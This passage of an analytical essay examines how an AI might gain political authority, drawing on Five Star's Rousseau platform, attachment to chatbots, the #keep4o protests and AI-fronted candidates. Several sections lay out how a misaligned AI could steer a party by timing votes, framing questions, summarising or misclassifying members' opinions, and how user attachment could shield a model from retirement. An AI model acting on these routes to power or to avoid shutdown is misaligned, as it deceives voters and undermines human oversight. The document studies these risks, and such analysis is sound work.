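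*The Impact of Online Participation Platforms on the Internal Democracy* (Deseriis and Vittori, 2019) compares what the party's rules allowed with what members could do in practice. Under the 2017 statute, only the political leader or the "guarantor", a post Grillo held for life, could call an online vote. A third of the members could in theory summon an assembly, but Rousseau had no forum, chat or mailing list through which they could find one another, while the leaders had everyone's contact details.

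This gave the leaders agenda control, the power to decide what people vote on, when, and with which options. Gerbaudo (2019), in *Are digital parties more democratic than traditional parties?*, found that leaders often announced votes by surprise and left members little time to decide. The leaders also controlled what members read before voting. When members voted in 2013 and 2014 on expelling dissident lawmakers, Grillo's site prominently displayed the case for expulsion and omitted the dissidents' side.

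Choosing when to hold a vote can be enough to change its result, even with an accurate count. Suppose that support for a proposal is usually a little below half but rises above it in one week out of six. A vote on a random date would probably fail. But a leader who could follow members' opinions and wait up to ten weeks for a majority would win about 84 percent of the time, if each week's opinion were independent of the last. An AI that members consulted every day would be very well placed to pick the week.

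Members could propose laws of their own, but each proposal had to compete with dozens of others in a special vote and pass a check for consistency with the party line. The leaders' proposals didn't have to do either. Members could also comment on bills that their representatives had drafted, though they couldn't reply to each other. Deseriis and Vittori cite the political scientist Lorenzo Mosca, who found that the discussion had clearly changed 22 of 326 bills that had received comments by the end of 2017. After the 2018 election, the newspaper *Il Foglio* revealed that the party had toned down some of the most radical parts of a program its members had already voted for.

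### Votes that nobody could check

After hackers broke into Rousseau in 2017, Italy's data protection authority investigated the platform for two years. Blitz Quotidiano's *M5S, 50mila euro di multa a Rousseau* quotes the authority's April 2019 decision, which found that a table stored outside the platform linked each vote to the voter's phone number and membership ID. Davide Casaleggio said his association had removed the phone numbers, but the authority replied that the IDs still identified people. Anyone with access could also read, change or delete results from the moment voting opened until the association certified them, sometimes days after voting closed.

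Nobody could reliably reconstruct what had happened, because the platform kept no adequate logs and, according to DLA Piper's *First GDPR fine issued in Italy*, its administrators shared accounts with wide powers. The authority fined the association 50,000 euros. The Associated Press (2019) reported that the association accused the authority's president, a former Democratic Party lawmaker, of bias, which the authority denied.

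The investigation showed that insiders could have altered a result, not that they had. But without proper logs, even an honest operator could not have proved its honesty. An AI that ran a party's votes would have the same problem unless someone else kept the records.

### How often members overruled their leaders

Turnout on the party's platforms fell from 64 percent in its first online primary, in December 2012, to an average of about 15 percent in 2017. The drop partly reflects the growth in membership. When members elected Luigi Di Maio as political leader in September 2017, turnout was only 28 percent, but about 37,000 people voted, compared with about 20,000 in 2012. The party also held far more votes in 2017 than in any earlier year, and Deseriis and Vittori note that turnout tends to be lower where referendums are frequent, as in Switzerland.

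Gerbaudo counted more than 40 internal referendums and only two defeats for the leadership, both in 2014. In one, 63 percent of voters supported repealing the crime of illegal immigration. In the other, 50.5 percent wanted Grillo to meet Matteo Renzi, who was forming a government. The leadership lost a third time in November 2019, when Di Maio wanted to sit out two regional elections and about 70 percent of voters rejected the plan. Leaders could sometimes ignore a result they disliked. When members in Genoa chose Marika Cassimatis as their candidate for mayor in 2017, Grillo disavowed her.

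Large majorities for the leadership don't prove manipulation. People who join a party tend to agree with its leaders, and leaders can avoid holding votes they expect to lose. But members' views on policy don't easily explain some of the results. In 2014, 78 percent voted to join a Eurosceptic group in the European Parliament. In January 2017, 78.5 percent voted to leave it for the pro-European liberals, who then turned the party down. Members approved a coalition with the League by 94 percent in 2018 and one with the Democratic Party by 79 percent in 2019. Circumstances had changed between these votes, but many members were probably endorsing their leaders' judgment more than any particular policy.

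### The digital party

Gerbaudo's *The Digital Party* treats Five Star as an example of a new kind of party organized like an internet platform. Membership is free, money comes from donations, and there are few officials between the leadership and the members. Dommett's *Defining the digital party* lists the features of Gerbaudo's model, including a charismatic "hyperleader" and a highly reactive "superbase" of members. The hyperleader is a celebrity who represents the party in the media and speaks to supporters directly through social networks. Members respond to the leader's proposals much as they might like or share a post, which Gerbaudo calls "reactive democracy".

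In parties run through a platform, the leader and all the members voting online take over decisions from local branches. In older parties, these branches recruited members, kept the membership lists, and gave members a place to meet and organize against the leadership. Rousseau, the Five Star Movement's online platform, did not give members such a place.

Podemos, the Spanish left-wing party, kept more of the traditional party structure than the Five Star Movement did. It had local branches, elected committees and a discussion forum, and an outside company handled its voting. Its leaders still won all 14 of the consultations that Deseriis and Vittori examined. A member's proposal needed the support of 10 percent of members to reach a binding vote. The most popular proposal got about 6,100 endorsements, a little over 1 percent of the membership in 2018.

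Podemos had a rare close vote in December 2016, when its two best-known leaders, Pablo Iglesias and Íñigo Errejón, proposed rival rules for the party's coming congress. Iglesias won by 41.6 percent to 39.1. Members voted on the same platform as before, but they had a real choice because the leaders disagreed.

The Pirate Parties of northern and central Europe tried harder to do without leaders. Their LiquidFeedback software let members vote on an issue themselves or delegate their vote to someone they trusted. But these parties soon lost momentum, and none has led a national government.

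### Wider participation or hidden power

Gerbaudo criticizes how digital parties' platforms work, but he credits the parties with reviving party democracy by drawing hundreds of thousands of people into online discussions. Members of most parties never vote on a coalition agreement. Five Star also opened political careers to people with no connections. Virginia Raggi won its nomination for mayor of Rome with 1,764 online votes and was elected in 2016.

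The Local's *The Five Star voting platform that could thwart Italy’s coalition deal* reports critics' charge that the Casaleggio family, which ran the movement's software, had controlled the movement from behind the scenes from the start. The family certainly had unusual influence for people who held no public office, and it had the technical means to interfere with votes.

The evidence is stronger, however, for control by the party's visible leaders. The statute gave them the power to call votes, and nobody has shown that the Casaleggios falsified one. One-sided votes also continued after the party switched from Rousseau to another provider, SkyVote, with the leaders still writing the rules. In October 2025 members re-elected Conte as party president with 89.3 percent of the vote. According to Particle.news' *Conte Reconfirmed as Five Star Movement Leader With 89.3% in Online Vote*, he was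 the only candidate on the ballot, because party screening and a requirement for 500 signatures had reduced 77 applicants to one.

A misaligned AI would therefore gain more from writing the questions a party puts to its members than from counting their votes. It could choose the options, time the ballot and summarize members' comments for the leadership without falsifying anything. Japan's Team Mirai and the promoters of Colombia's Gaitana have already used AI to gather and sort supporters' views. The AI may also need to influence only a small number of people. Fewer than 45,000 Five Star members voted on the 2018 coalition with the League, in a country of 60 million.

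Italian law limited what those members could decide. The constitution leaves lawmakers free to vote as they wish. Members could use the platform to end a lawmaker's career in the party, but lawmakers whom Five Star expelled kept their seats in parliament.

### How the party broke with its platform and its founder

By early 2021 the party and Davide Casaleggio's association were fighting over unpaid contributions and control of the movement. *Italy’s failed digital democracy dream is a warning* reports that Rousseau stopped hosting the party's votes in April, just as the party needed a vote to make Conte its leader. The association also held the members' contact details, and without them the party might have had to rebuild its membership from scratch.

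The party appealed to the data protection authority, which sided with it on June 1. Under European law, a company that handles personal data on a client's behalf must return the data when the service ends if the client asks for it. The party recovered its list and moved to a new provider. In August, members approved Conte with 92.8 percent of the vote.

The party's leaders broke with Casaleggio with a regulator's help, and members never voted on removing him. A party could recover its mailing list from an AI's operator in the same way, but it might lose the loyalty of members who had joined because of the AI.

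In November 2024, members voted to abolish Grillo's post of guarantor, with 63 percent supporting Conte's proposal. Grillo demanded a second vote and urged his supporters to abstain, hoping that turnout would fall below the required half. Il Sole 24 Ore's *The clash in the 5-Star Movement* reports that turnout reached 64.9 percent, and that 80.6 percent of voters again chose to abolish the post. This shows that a founder can lose a movement built around his name. But the members were siding with their current leader on a question he had put to them, so the result doesn't show that they could have removed a founder who still controlled the agenda.

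Grillo still claims the party's symbol. Modica (2026), in *Grillo*, quotes him saying that a judge may rule in January that it is his. A lawyer involved in earlier litigation argues in il Giornale's *Il simbolo è di Grillo, lo dicono tutte le altre sentenze* (2026) that previous rulings support his claim to the name and symbol. Whoever owned the brand of an AI-led movement might have similar power over it, even after its members had turned to someone else.

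Governing also destroyed much of Five Star's appeal as an outsider. Its vote share fell by more than half between 2018 and 2022, even though it had introduced a minimum income for poor households, one of its main promises. *To Be or Not to Be ‘Rousseauian’* traces how the party gradually gave up its digital ideals after 2018 and adopted a more traditional structure in 2021. In 2024 members relaxed the two-term limit, which was meant to keep out career politicians, and in 2026 the party formally joined the center-left alliance.

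Several things contributed to the decline, including a split led by Di Maio shortly before the 2022 election. But Five Star never had a parliamentary majority of its own, so it could govern only with the parties it had promised to remove from power. A party that fronted for an AI would face the same problem unless, like Bukele's, it won a majority.

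## Charisma and attachment to virtual figures

Five Star's members were loyal to Beppe Grillo and later Giuseppe Conte, not to the software that counted their votes. An AI could control a party through such software without being liked. But to win the kind of support Hugo Chávez had, it would need people to be loyal to it personally. Millions of people are already fond of chatbots, virtual singers and virtual streamers, but it is much less clear that they would obey one.

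### What Weber meant by charisma

The leaders in Weyland's definition of populism usually have charismatic authority. Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, contrasted this with authority that people accept because of law or custom.

For Weber, charisma depends on how followers regard a leader, whatever the leader is really like. He counted Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, as charismatic even though he thought Smith might have been a swindler. *Charisma disenchanted* (2013) likewise argues that charismatic authority comes more from followers' recognition than from the leader's magnetism. On this reading, an AI without an inner life could be charismatic if its followers believed it was extraordinary. Weber did define charisma as a quality of an individual personality, which seems to rule out software. But Barisione's *Reviving Meta-personal charisma in Max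 Weber* points to other passages where Weber locates charisma in institutions, roles and the rituals that install people in office.

Charismatic leaders have to keep delivering results, as Weyland stresses, and their followers may blame them even for bad luck. Weber noted that Chinese emperors did public penance for droughts, because people took a drought as a sign that the emperor lacked the virtue to rule. If an AI ran an economy, people might likewise blame it for recessions it hadn't caused.

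Charisma is also hard to sustain after the leader is gone. The Encyclopedia of Religion and Society's *Routinization* explains that a movement survives only if it finds an orderly way to decide who holds power next, such as inheritance or legal rules. An AI doesn't age, but companies replace their models every year or two. Chávez's endorsement didn't make Nicolás Maduro charismatic, and an AI's followers may similarly reject the new version.

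A misaligned AI might not need its charisma to last. In Tunisia, Kais Saied used his popular support to gain formal powers, and he kept them after that support faded.

### From broadcast voices to chatbots

In 1956 Donald Horton and Richard Wohl used the term parasocial interaction for the sense of intimacy that audiences develop with people they know only from radio or television. They relied on observing broadcasters, not on experiments, according to AURA Lab's *Parasocial interaction*. One of their examples was the Lonesome Gal, an American radio host who gave no name and spoke to each listener as if he were her only sweetheart. Men sent her thousands of letters, many proposing marriage.

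The Lonesome Gal couldn't hear her listeners, and she told them all the same things. A chatbot responds to what a user has just typed, and it may bring up the same subject months later. Researchers still call attachment to chatbots parasocial, because the user has feelings for the system and, as far as anyone knows, the system has none in return. Private conversation makes the bond more personal, but it leaves users without a shared broadcast to discuss with other fans.

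Virtual performers still have that shared audience. The Japanese company Crypton Future Media created the singer Hatsune Miku in 2007 as the face of a voice-synthesis program. Fans write most of her songs and fill concert halls to watch a projection of her perform them, and one fan, Akihiko Kondo, held a wedding ceremony with her in 2018. But whoever writes a song decides what she sings, so fans get no direction from her, and she resembles one of Laclau's empty signifiers more than a leader.

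Most virtual streamers are human performers who appear as animated characters. Kizuna AI, the character who popularized the format, had a human voice actor despite the name. When her producers gave the role to additional actors in 2019, many fans objected, and the producers later turned some of the new versions into separate characters. The character's design had not changed, so those fans were evidently attached to the performer behind it.

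### AI companions

Some young people form relationships with AI companions, which have no performer behind them. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third of them had used AI as a companion, and 68 percent had asked it for advice. Most of these relationships don't sound intense. In most countries, young people were more likely to rate their AI companionship medium than high or low. But almost half of the Australians with AI friends rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12 percent in Poland. About 93 percent of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship.

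People who used AI as a friend also reported more loneliness, but the survey couldn't show which caused the other.

Adults form such bonds too. According to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026), 27 percent of American adults who use the internet have significant social or emotional interactions with AI. A third of that group, or about 9 percent of adult internet users, considers the AI a friend.

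Surveys can't show whether a chatbot's behavior creates attachment or whether people inclined to attachment seek out chatbots. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues tested this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). They adjusted the internal workings of one language model to make five versions, from cold and formal to very warm, and randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to them. Participants talked to the AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

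In the first session, people rated the warm versions of the AI 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. But people who talked to warm versions were sadder when conversations ended, by about 6 points on average, and this difference grew over the month. At the end, 44 percent of all participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to their AI. About 23 percent came to want the AI more while liking it less. This pattern appeared in about one more person out of every 23 with warm versions than with cold ones.

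Attachment of this kind may be more durable than Weber's charisma, because it grew even as participants enjoyed the AI less. They didn't find the warm versions more helpful, but they became more inclined to see the AI as a friend rather than a tool, and somewhat more likely to believe that AI systems are conscious. People who believe an AI is conscious might object to switching it off. The warmest version put people off, however, so an AI that tried too hard to be loved could fail.

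### Protests over withdrawn models

The strongest evidence of loyalty comes from users who lost an AI they were attached to. In February 2023 the company behind the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, cites research in which users felt betrayed and described the change as equivalent to their companion's death. The company restored the feature for existing users the next month. When another app, Soulmate, closed later that year, some users mourned the loss as an irreversible death, while others tried to recreate their companion on a different service.

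A much larger company faced similar protests in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Within days, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option for paying users. Lai studied 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o from that week and the next. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and about 13 percent described depending on it for work or other practical tasks.

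Other users were angry that OpenAI had taken away a choice they had paid for. Lai concludes that this loss of choice helped turn private grievances into a collective protest about rights, although the evidence is a correlation among posts. The protest looks like a small version of Laclau's chain of equivalence, since it joined complaints about a lost friend, a disrupted business and a broken subscription promise under one slogan against one company.

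OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and did so on February 13. For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that activity peaked around the retirement. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37 percent cited trust or an ongoing relationship and 29 percent cited users' rights. Of all the posts clear enough to classify, about 11 percent were mainly about organizing, such as circulating petitions, and only 2 percent were mainly about switching to something else.

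This time the protest failed. One reason OpenAI gave was that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure left out people who would have used it but weren't paying, and it still meant hundreds of thousands of people, since the service had hundreds of millions of users. Far fewer campaigned. The posts in Wu's collection came from 6,270 accounts, with about ten posts each. A few thousand committed people can embarrass a company but would hardly affect a national election.

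The protesters wanted to keep using GPT-4o, so their campaign is better evidence that attached users would resist a shutdown than that they would give an AI authority. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. An AI could gain this protection without planning to, because its developers had trained it to be pleasant company.

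### Politicians' digital personas

Human politicians have used virtual figures to win support. In Indonesia's 2024 presidential election, Prabowo Subianto appeared on billboards as a chubby-cheeked cartoon made with AI. He is a former general long accused of human rights abuses, which he denies, and the cartoon may have softened his image with young voters. He won almost 59 percent of the vote, but his running mate was the son of the popular outgoing president, so it is hard to tell how much the cartoon contributed.

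In December 2023, while Pakistan's former prime minister Imran Khan was in prison, his party played a speech in an AI copy of his voice at an online rally. The party had written the speech from notes he passed to his lawyers. The authorities denied the party its ballot symbol, so its candidates ran as independents in February 2024. They won more seats than any party, and an AI-voiced victory speech followed. Khan's supporters knew a real man had gone to prison. The software only let them hear from him, much as Juan Perón's letters kept Argentines in touch with their exiled leader.

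In India, a party in Tamil Nadu made AI videos of its former leader M. Karunanidhi, who had died in 2018. In one, his likeness praised the leadership of his son, the state's chief minister. The party was using new technology for routinization, drawing on a dead leader's charisma to support his heir.

In all three cases, supporters were loyal to a person, for reasons other than the technology. Albania's AI minister, Diella, has a woman's face and a folk costume, but its standing comes from the prime minister who appointed it. Personas like Khan's are more relevant to an AI working through a human front. Supporters who accept a cloned voice as their leader's can't easily tell who wrote the words, and a leader in prison may have no quick way to disown them.

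### From attachment to obedience

Weber distinguished authority from influence. Someone may get their way by being attractive or good at arguing, but they have authority only if others are likely to obey their commands because they are commands. People can love an AI companion and still ignore its views on taxes. The 68 percent of young people who had asked AI for advice didn't necessarily take it.

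No published study seems to have tested whether attachment to an AI increases its political influence. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) suggests that companions could be more persuasive than ordinary chatbots, because they may know users intimately and users become attached to them, but this is a conjecture. Kirk and colleagues came close to a test by randomly varying both the AI's warmth and the subject of conversation, with some participants discussing British policy for a month. But they report results on attachment, well-being and beliefs about AI, not on changes in participants' political opinions.

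Experiments on persuasion don't show whether attachment to a chatbot makes people more likely to act on its political requests. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) varies a chatbot's warmth while people decide on a fictional budget, but the participants have only just met the chatbot. Changing a user's opinion may also not be enough to get them to act, since *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) finds that the conversations that changed attitudes most were not the ones that best moved people to act. A direct test would take people who had used a companion chatbot for months and compare how they respond to the same political request from it and from an unfamiliar chatbot.

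Even if attached users obeyed, they might not form a movement. Weber described a charismatic following as a community with an emotional bond, whose members recognize the same leader. Companion users each have their own version. One post in Lai's study mourned "Solace", apparently the user's own name for GPT-4o. Another user's companion would have had a different name, history and manner. If each version also adapted to its user's politics, users with opposite views could all believe the AI agreed with them, much as rival Peronist factions each believed Perón was on their side during his exile.

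Whoever controls the system could overcome some of this separation. An AI could send all its users the same message on the same day, or put users in the same town in touch with each other. It would then have to defend the same position to everyone, and would lose some of the users who had assumed it agreed with them. The #keep4o protesters found one another without such help, because they shared a grievance over the withdrawal and could meet on X.

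Some AI personas have had a shared following from the start. A language model writes what Neuro-sama, a streamer on the video site Twitch, says, and its viewers watch the same broadcast and talk to each other during it. In January 2025 they set what was then Twitch's record for a burst of paid subscriptions and tips. But the character's human creator often appears alongside it, so some of the viewers' loyalty is probably to him.

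Other groups treat an AI persona more like a prophet. In 2025 some ChatGPT users gathered on Reddit and Discord around personas that they believed had awakened inside the chatbot. They exchanged prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's accounts, and adopted a shared mystical vocabulary of spirals and recursion. These groups had a common object of devotion and contact among followers, both of which private companionship lacks. Nobody has a reliable count of their members, and their interest was mostly spiritual.

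Truth Terminal, an AI account on X, had a more measurable effect. In 2024 it posted about a mock religion based on an obscene internet meme, and an anonymous developer created a cryptocurrency on the same theme. After the account endorsed the coin, buyers pushed its total market value above $1 billion for a time. Many strangers acted on the same AI's endorsement, but they hoped to get rich, and a good number of them knew the religion was a joke.

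## AI-fronted candidates in real elections

Since 2018, AI-fronted candidates have run for office in Japan, Britain, the United States and Colombia. An AI-fronted candidate is a person who promises to let an AI system make or guide their decisions in office. These elections are the most direct test so far of premise 3, that citizens can accept an AI system as an outsider, and almost all the candidates lost badly.

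| Year | Election | Promise | Person legally on the ballot | Votes or place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Mayor of Tama, Tokyo | AI would draw up policy from city data | Michihito Matsuda | About 4,000 | About 9% |
| 2019 | Tama city council | AI would make policy | Hiromi Izawa (AI Party) | Second to last | – |
| 2022 | Mayor of Tama | AI would make policy | Jumbo Matsuda (AI Party) | Third | – |
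| 2024 | Town assembly of Kosaka, Japan | AI would make policy | Tsukasa Yuji (AI Party) | Won a seat | – |
| 2024 | UK Parliament, Brighton Pavilion | The MP would follow policies that residents shaped through an AI | Steve Endacott, listed as "AI Steve" | 179 | 0.3% |
| 2024 | Governor of Tokyo | AI would make policy | AI Party nominee, listed as "AI Mayor" | 17th of 56 | – |
| 2024 | Mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming (primary) | A chatbot, VIC, would make every decision | Victor Miller | 327 of 11,036 | 3.0% |
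| 2025 | Mayor of Musashimurayama and Koganei city council, Japan | AI would make policy | AI Party nominees | Lost both | – |
| 2026 | Colombian Congress, Indigenous seats | Lawmakers would vote as an online community decided through an AI, Gaitana | Carlos Redondo and Luz Rincón | Under 3,000 | Under 2% |

The one winner came from Japan's AI Party, which has about 30 members, and ran in Kosaka, a town of a few thousand people. Voters there probably care more about knowing a candidate personally than about the party's ideas on AI.

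### Whether the AI cost them votes

Matsuda had also run for mayor of Tama in 2014, without AI. He received 3,509 votes to Hiroyuki Abe's 31,828, or about 10 percent of their combined vote, according to SoraNews24's *Candidate running for mayor in one of Tokyo's districts wants AI to* (2018). In 2018, with a robot on his posters, he took about 9 percent, although another challenger split the vote against Abe. The AI seems to have made little difference.

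AI Steve came last of eight in Brighton, but only five votes behind Carl Buckfield, a minor candidate who wasn't fronted by an AI. According to Beyond the Vote's *Steve AI*, 459 independents stood in that general election and seven won, or about 1.5 percent. If AI-fronted candidates had the same chance, four of them would all lose about 94 percent of the time. Obscure independents nearly always lose, so a few defeats can't show that voters object to AI in particular.

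Miller's loss in Cheyenne is harder to blame on obscurity. StateScoop's *Cheyenne, Wyoming, elects human mayor* reports that his campaign drew coverage in major American publications and in Europe and Asia. He still finished fourth of six, with 327 votes to the incumbent's 6,286.

Voters had little reason for confidence in these systems. Matsuda's first campaign came before modern chatbots existed. Miller built VIC on ChatGPT, and a Princeton professor compared his plan to replacing a car with a cardboard cutout of one. Gaitana ran on three small servers, and Redondo, its creator, admitted that its data security needed work. None of these systems had governed anything. Nor had any of them exposed a crooked contract or advised millions of people, as the AI in the invented country had done before anyone suggested that it should govern. The results are therefore evidence against the idea that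 distrustful voters will take any AI over a politician, but they provide little evidence about an AI that voters already know and rely on.

### What the candidates promised

Matsuda came closest to the anti-corruption pitch in 2018. CNN Türk's *Bu robot belediye başkanlığına aday* quotes him promising that an AI mayor would leave no room for bribery, favoritism or emotion, and that 99 people in 100 would be satisfied. The AI Party later adopted the slogan "Fair politics without ties". It argued that an AI could stop politicians from steering money to their friends by analyzing residents' needs and forcing changes to the budget.

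Gaitana's promoters also campaigned against the political class. Co-founder Natalia Aase told Acosta (2026, *‘Gaitana IA’*) that the project grew out of a wish to prevent corruption. Redondo presented it as a challenge to sitting politicians and to the way they decide on laws.

Miller's appeal was mostly technocratic. He promised competence from an AI presented as having data and no interests. He admired how ChatGPT processed long city documents and considered it much smarter than himself or the country's public servants. His concession letter described self-interest and bias as flaws of people in general and did not single out Cheyenne's leaders.

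The AI Steve and Gaitana campaigns promised to carry out what people voted for. Residents of Brighton could talk to AI Steve at any hour. Endacott, a businessman who chaired the company behind its voice software, said he would follow the policies that a panel of locals approved. Andrew Gray, a lawyer who stood in a 2023 by-election in the north of England, had already tried something similar, taking his pledges from Polis, a program that collects residents' statements and uses statistics to find where they agree.

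None of these candidates seems to have claimed that he or his AI alone represented the people, so by Müller's test none was a populist. Unlike Silvio Berlusconi and Jimmy Morales, none of them ran just after a scandal had discredited all the main parties. The five premises describe an AI running with a populist message in a country that has just lost faith in its politicians, and no election has yet combined the two.

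### How Gaitana would have voted

Gaitana has the face of a blue-skinned woman and the name of a 16th-century Indigenous leader. Members of the Zenú people, on Colombia's Caribbean coast, based its procedure on their own custom of gathering around tables to discuss a subject until they reach a consensus. From Acosta's account and Ynetnews' *AI enters politics*, it would have worked like this:

1. Colombians join through a link and propose subjects for debate, such as health care or women's rights.
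2. When a bill comes before Congress, Gaitana condenses it into a few graphics. A 200-page bill would become five.
3. Members read the graphics and give their opinions.
4. Gaitana sorts each opinion into "yes" or "no" and counts them.
5. The side with more than half of the total wins, and at least 100 people have to approve a decision.
6. The human lawmaker votes accordingly in Congress.

Much of the power lies in the second and fourth steps. Most members would know a bill only through the five graphics, so whatever Gaitana left out would play no part in the debate. Somebody or something has to choose what goes into the graphics, even if, as Aase says, Gaitana only organizes what users tell it and is not a generative AI like ChatGPT.

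How Gaitana sorts members' opinions matters most when a vote is close. If 1,000 members respond, with 520 against a bill and 480 in favor, and Gaitana misreads 21 of the objections as support, the bill wins by 501 to 499. The project records its data on a blockchain, which makes later tampering easy to detect but would also preserve any misread answers. Members could catch such errors only if they could see how Gaitana had classified their own answers. An outsider could also check a sample.

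Aase argues that a corrupt interest can manipulate one lawmaker but not a hundred people whose identities it doesn't know. This is a reasonable defense against bribery, but it doesn't protect members from the system itself, which reads all their opinions and writes the summaries they rely on. The threshold is also low, since 100 people would be at most 1 percent of a community that Ynetnews put at more than 10,000.

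The community also had many more members than Gaitana had votes. Fewer than 3,000 people marked "IA", the Spanish abbreviation for artificial intelligence, on their ballots. Some members were probably too young to vote, and others may have preferred another candidate. Joining an online debate takes little effort, so Gaitana's backers couldn't assume that members would vote for it.

### The natural-person rule

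Election law in all four countries requires candidates to be human, often indirectly through requirements such as citizenship, a minimum age or voter registration. In Wyoming, officials pointed out that an AI bot is not a "qualified elector". Miller had wanted VIC's name on the ballot, but the city replaced it with his own after Wyoming's secretary of state objected. Colombia's authorities approved Redondo and Rincón as candidates, although their ballot entry advertised the AI.

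All the campaigns got around the rule by running a human who promised to obey the AI. Miller called himself the AI's "meat avatar" and, after losing, coined the term "rationally bound delegate" for a politician who makes this promise. The rule prevents an AI from winning formal authority, but an elected human who obeys it can still give it effective authority.

The promise isn't legally binding. If Miller had won and then ignored VIC, his voters could have done little before the next election. They also couldn't have been sure which AI they were getting. OpenAI cut off access to VIC during the campaign because OpenAI's rules barred political campaigning, and GZERO Media's *The AI who lost an election* reports that Miller later relaunched the chatbot on another OpenAI model. A voter who had tested the first version and liked its answers would have had no say over its replacement.

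Some executive decisions have further protection. English courts, for example, can quash a decision if the responsible official let somebody else dictate it, so a council leader who signed whatever an AI produced might lose in court. Legislators can vote for almost any reason, including that an AI told them to, so an AI working through a human front would face fewer legal obstacles in a parliament than in a mayor's office.

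Recent American measures on the legal status of AI would not prevent an elected human from following an AI's instructions. Utah passed a law in 2024 that forbids the state to recognize AI as a legal person. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also stop AI systems from owning property, marrying or serving as company directors. A ban on politicians obeying an AI would be hard to enforce, since a politician who only takes advice from one may cast the same votes.

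### Projects that never reached a ballot

Many of the best-known AI politicians never faced voters. SAM, a chatbot that a group in New Zealand introduced in 2017, was supposed to stand in the 2020 election but didn't. In 2023 it became a project called Parker Politics. Supporters of Alisa, a voice assistant from the Russian technology company Yandex, campaigned online for it to run against Vladimir Putin in the 2018 presidential election, but it was never an official candidate.

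Several of these projects were closer to art than to politics. Around 2000, a group of artists in Gdańsk promoted a virtual presidential candidate, Wiktoria Cukt, with the slogan "Politicians are unnecessary." Denmark's Synthetic Party, founded in 2022, trained its chatbot leader on texts from fringe parties to represent the roughly 20 percent of Danes who don't vote. The party never collected the signatures it needed to stand. Its founder later brought together AI parties from several countries at an art gallery in Aarhus.

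Shinji Ishimaru, a former small-city mayor who had come second in the 2024 election for governor of Tokyo, launched the Japanese party Path to Rebirth in January 2025. It contested more than 50 seats that year and won none, and Ishimaru quit. His successor, a 25-year-old doctoral student named Koki Okumura, announced in September that an AI in the form of a penguin would lead the party and that he would be its assistant.

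The AI penguin never became the party's legal leader. *AI have a dream?* (Lau and Asada) quotes Okumura as saying that the party's formal representative had to be human, so he kept the post. He gave no date for the AI to start work and hadn't yet shown what the penguin would look like. It is unclear whether the AI has made any decisions since then. *Japanese political party to install AI as leader after election losses* (The Sun Malaysia, 2025) explains that the party had no policy platform and let its members set their own, so the AI would have had few decisions to make.

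### A party that uses AI as a tool

Another Japanese party did far better with AI by keeping humans in charge. Takahiro Anno, an AI engineer and science fiction writer, ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024 and came fifth with more than 150,000 votes, in the same race where "AI Mayor" finished 17th. He founded Team Mirai, or "Team Future", in May 2025 and won a seat in the upper house that July. Asia Times reports that in February 2026 the party won 3.97 million votes, or 6.9 percent, and 11 of the 465 lower house seats, more than the five it had hoped for.

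Team Mirai's pitch resembles the AI Party's in one respect. In its official election bulletin for 2025, Team Mirai advertised no political ties, corporate donations or fundraising parties, and promised to end back-room politics. But it doesn't treat other parties as enemies of the people. Schneier on Security's *Japan’s Team Mirai Uses Tech to Bolster Democracy, Not Undermine It* reports that the governing Liberal Democratic Party has agreed to use two of Team Mirai's tools, one that explains bills and one that tracks political money.

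Team Mirai's chatbot answered nearly 39,000 questions about the party's program and collected about 6,200 suggestions, but people decided what to do with those suggestions. While other parties promised to cut the consumption tax, Team Mirai's leaders chose to keep it and offer tax relief to families with children. Analysts cited in The Star's *The AI Evangelists on a mission to shake up Japan* (2026) consider such contrarian positions a critical reason for the party's success, so many of its voters may have cared more about taxes than about AI.

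Team Mirai took 11 percent of the proportional vote among people with no party allegiance, well above its share of the whole electorate. An AI outsider would need these voters too. They were willing to support a party full of engineers that talked constantly about AI, as long as they could hold a person responsible. The comparison with the AI Party is imperfect, though, because Anno also had better credentials, a professional organization and about $1 million in public funding that the party received for the upper-house seat it won in 2025.

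### Colombia chooses a human outsider

About three months after Gaitana's defeat, Colombia elected a populist outsider, Abelardo de la Espriella, as president. He is a wealthy criminal defense lawyer who had never held office and started his right-wing movement in July 2025. The party backing him won four Senate seats in the same March elections in which Gaitana won no seat, according to Directorio Legislativo's *Colombia Informe Postelectoral Marzo 2026* (2026).

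Abelardo de la Espriella won Colombia's presidential runoff on June 21 with 49.66 percent of the certified vote, against 48.70 percent for the left-wing senator Iván Cepeda, and his term is to begin on August 7 (Teletica, *Abelardo de la Espriella es proclamado presidente electo de Colombia*, 2026). His certified total of 12,960,166 votes was only 624 higher than in the preliminary count (Alsema, *CNE confirms outcome*, 2026). Cepeda challenged almost half of the tally sheets before he conceded, and observers from Cohesia, a French organization, criticized the process as seriously deficient.

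De la Espriella's victory shows that Colombians were willing to elect an outsider, so a lack of interest in outsiders doesn't explain Gaitana's defeat. But the two campaigns were hardly comparable. He was already rich and famous, had Donald Trump's endorsement, and was running for president. Gaitana was a community project competing for seats reserved for Indigenous representatives. De la Espriella could also unite voters who wanted to keep the left from holding on to the presidency. Gaitana could not offer to oppose the left, because it had promised to vote however its members decided.

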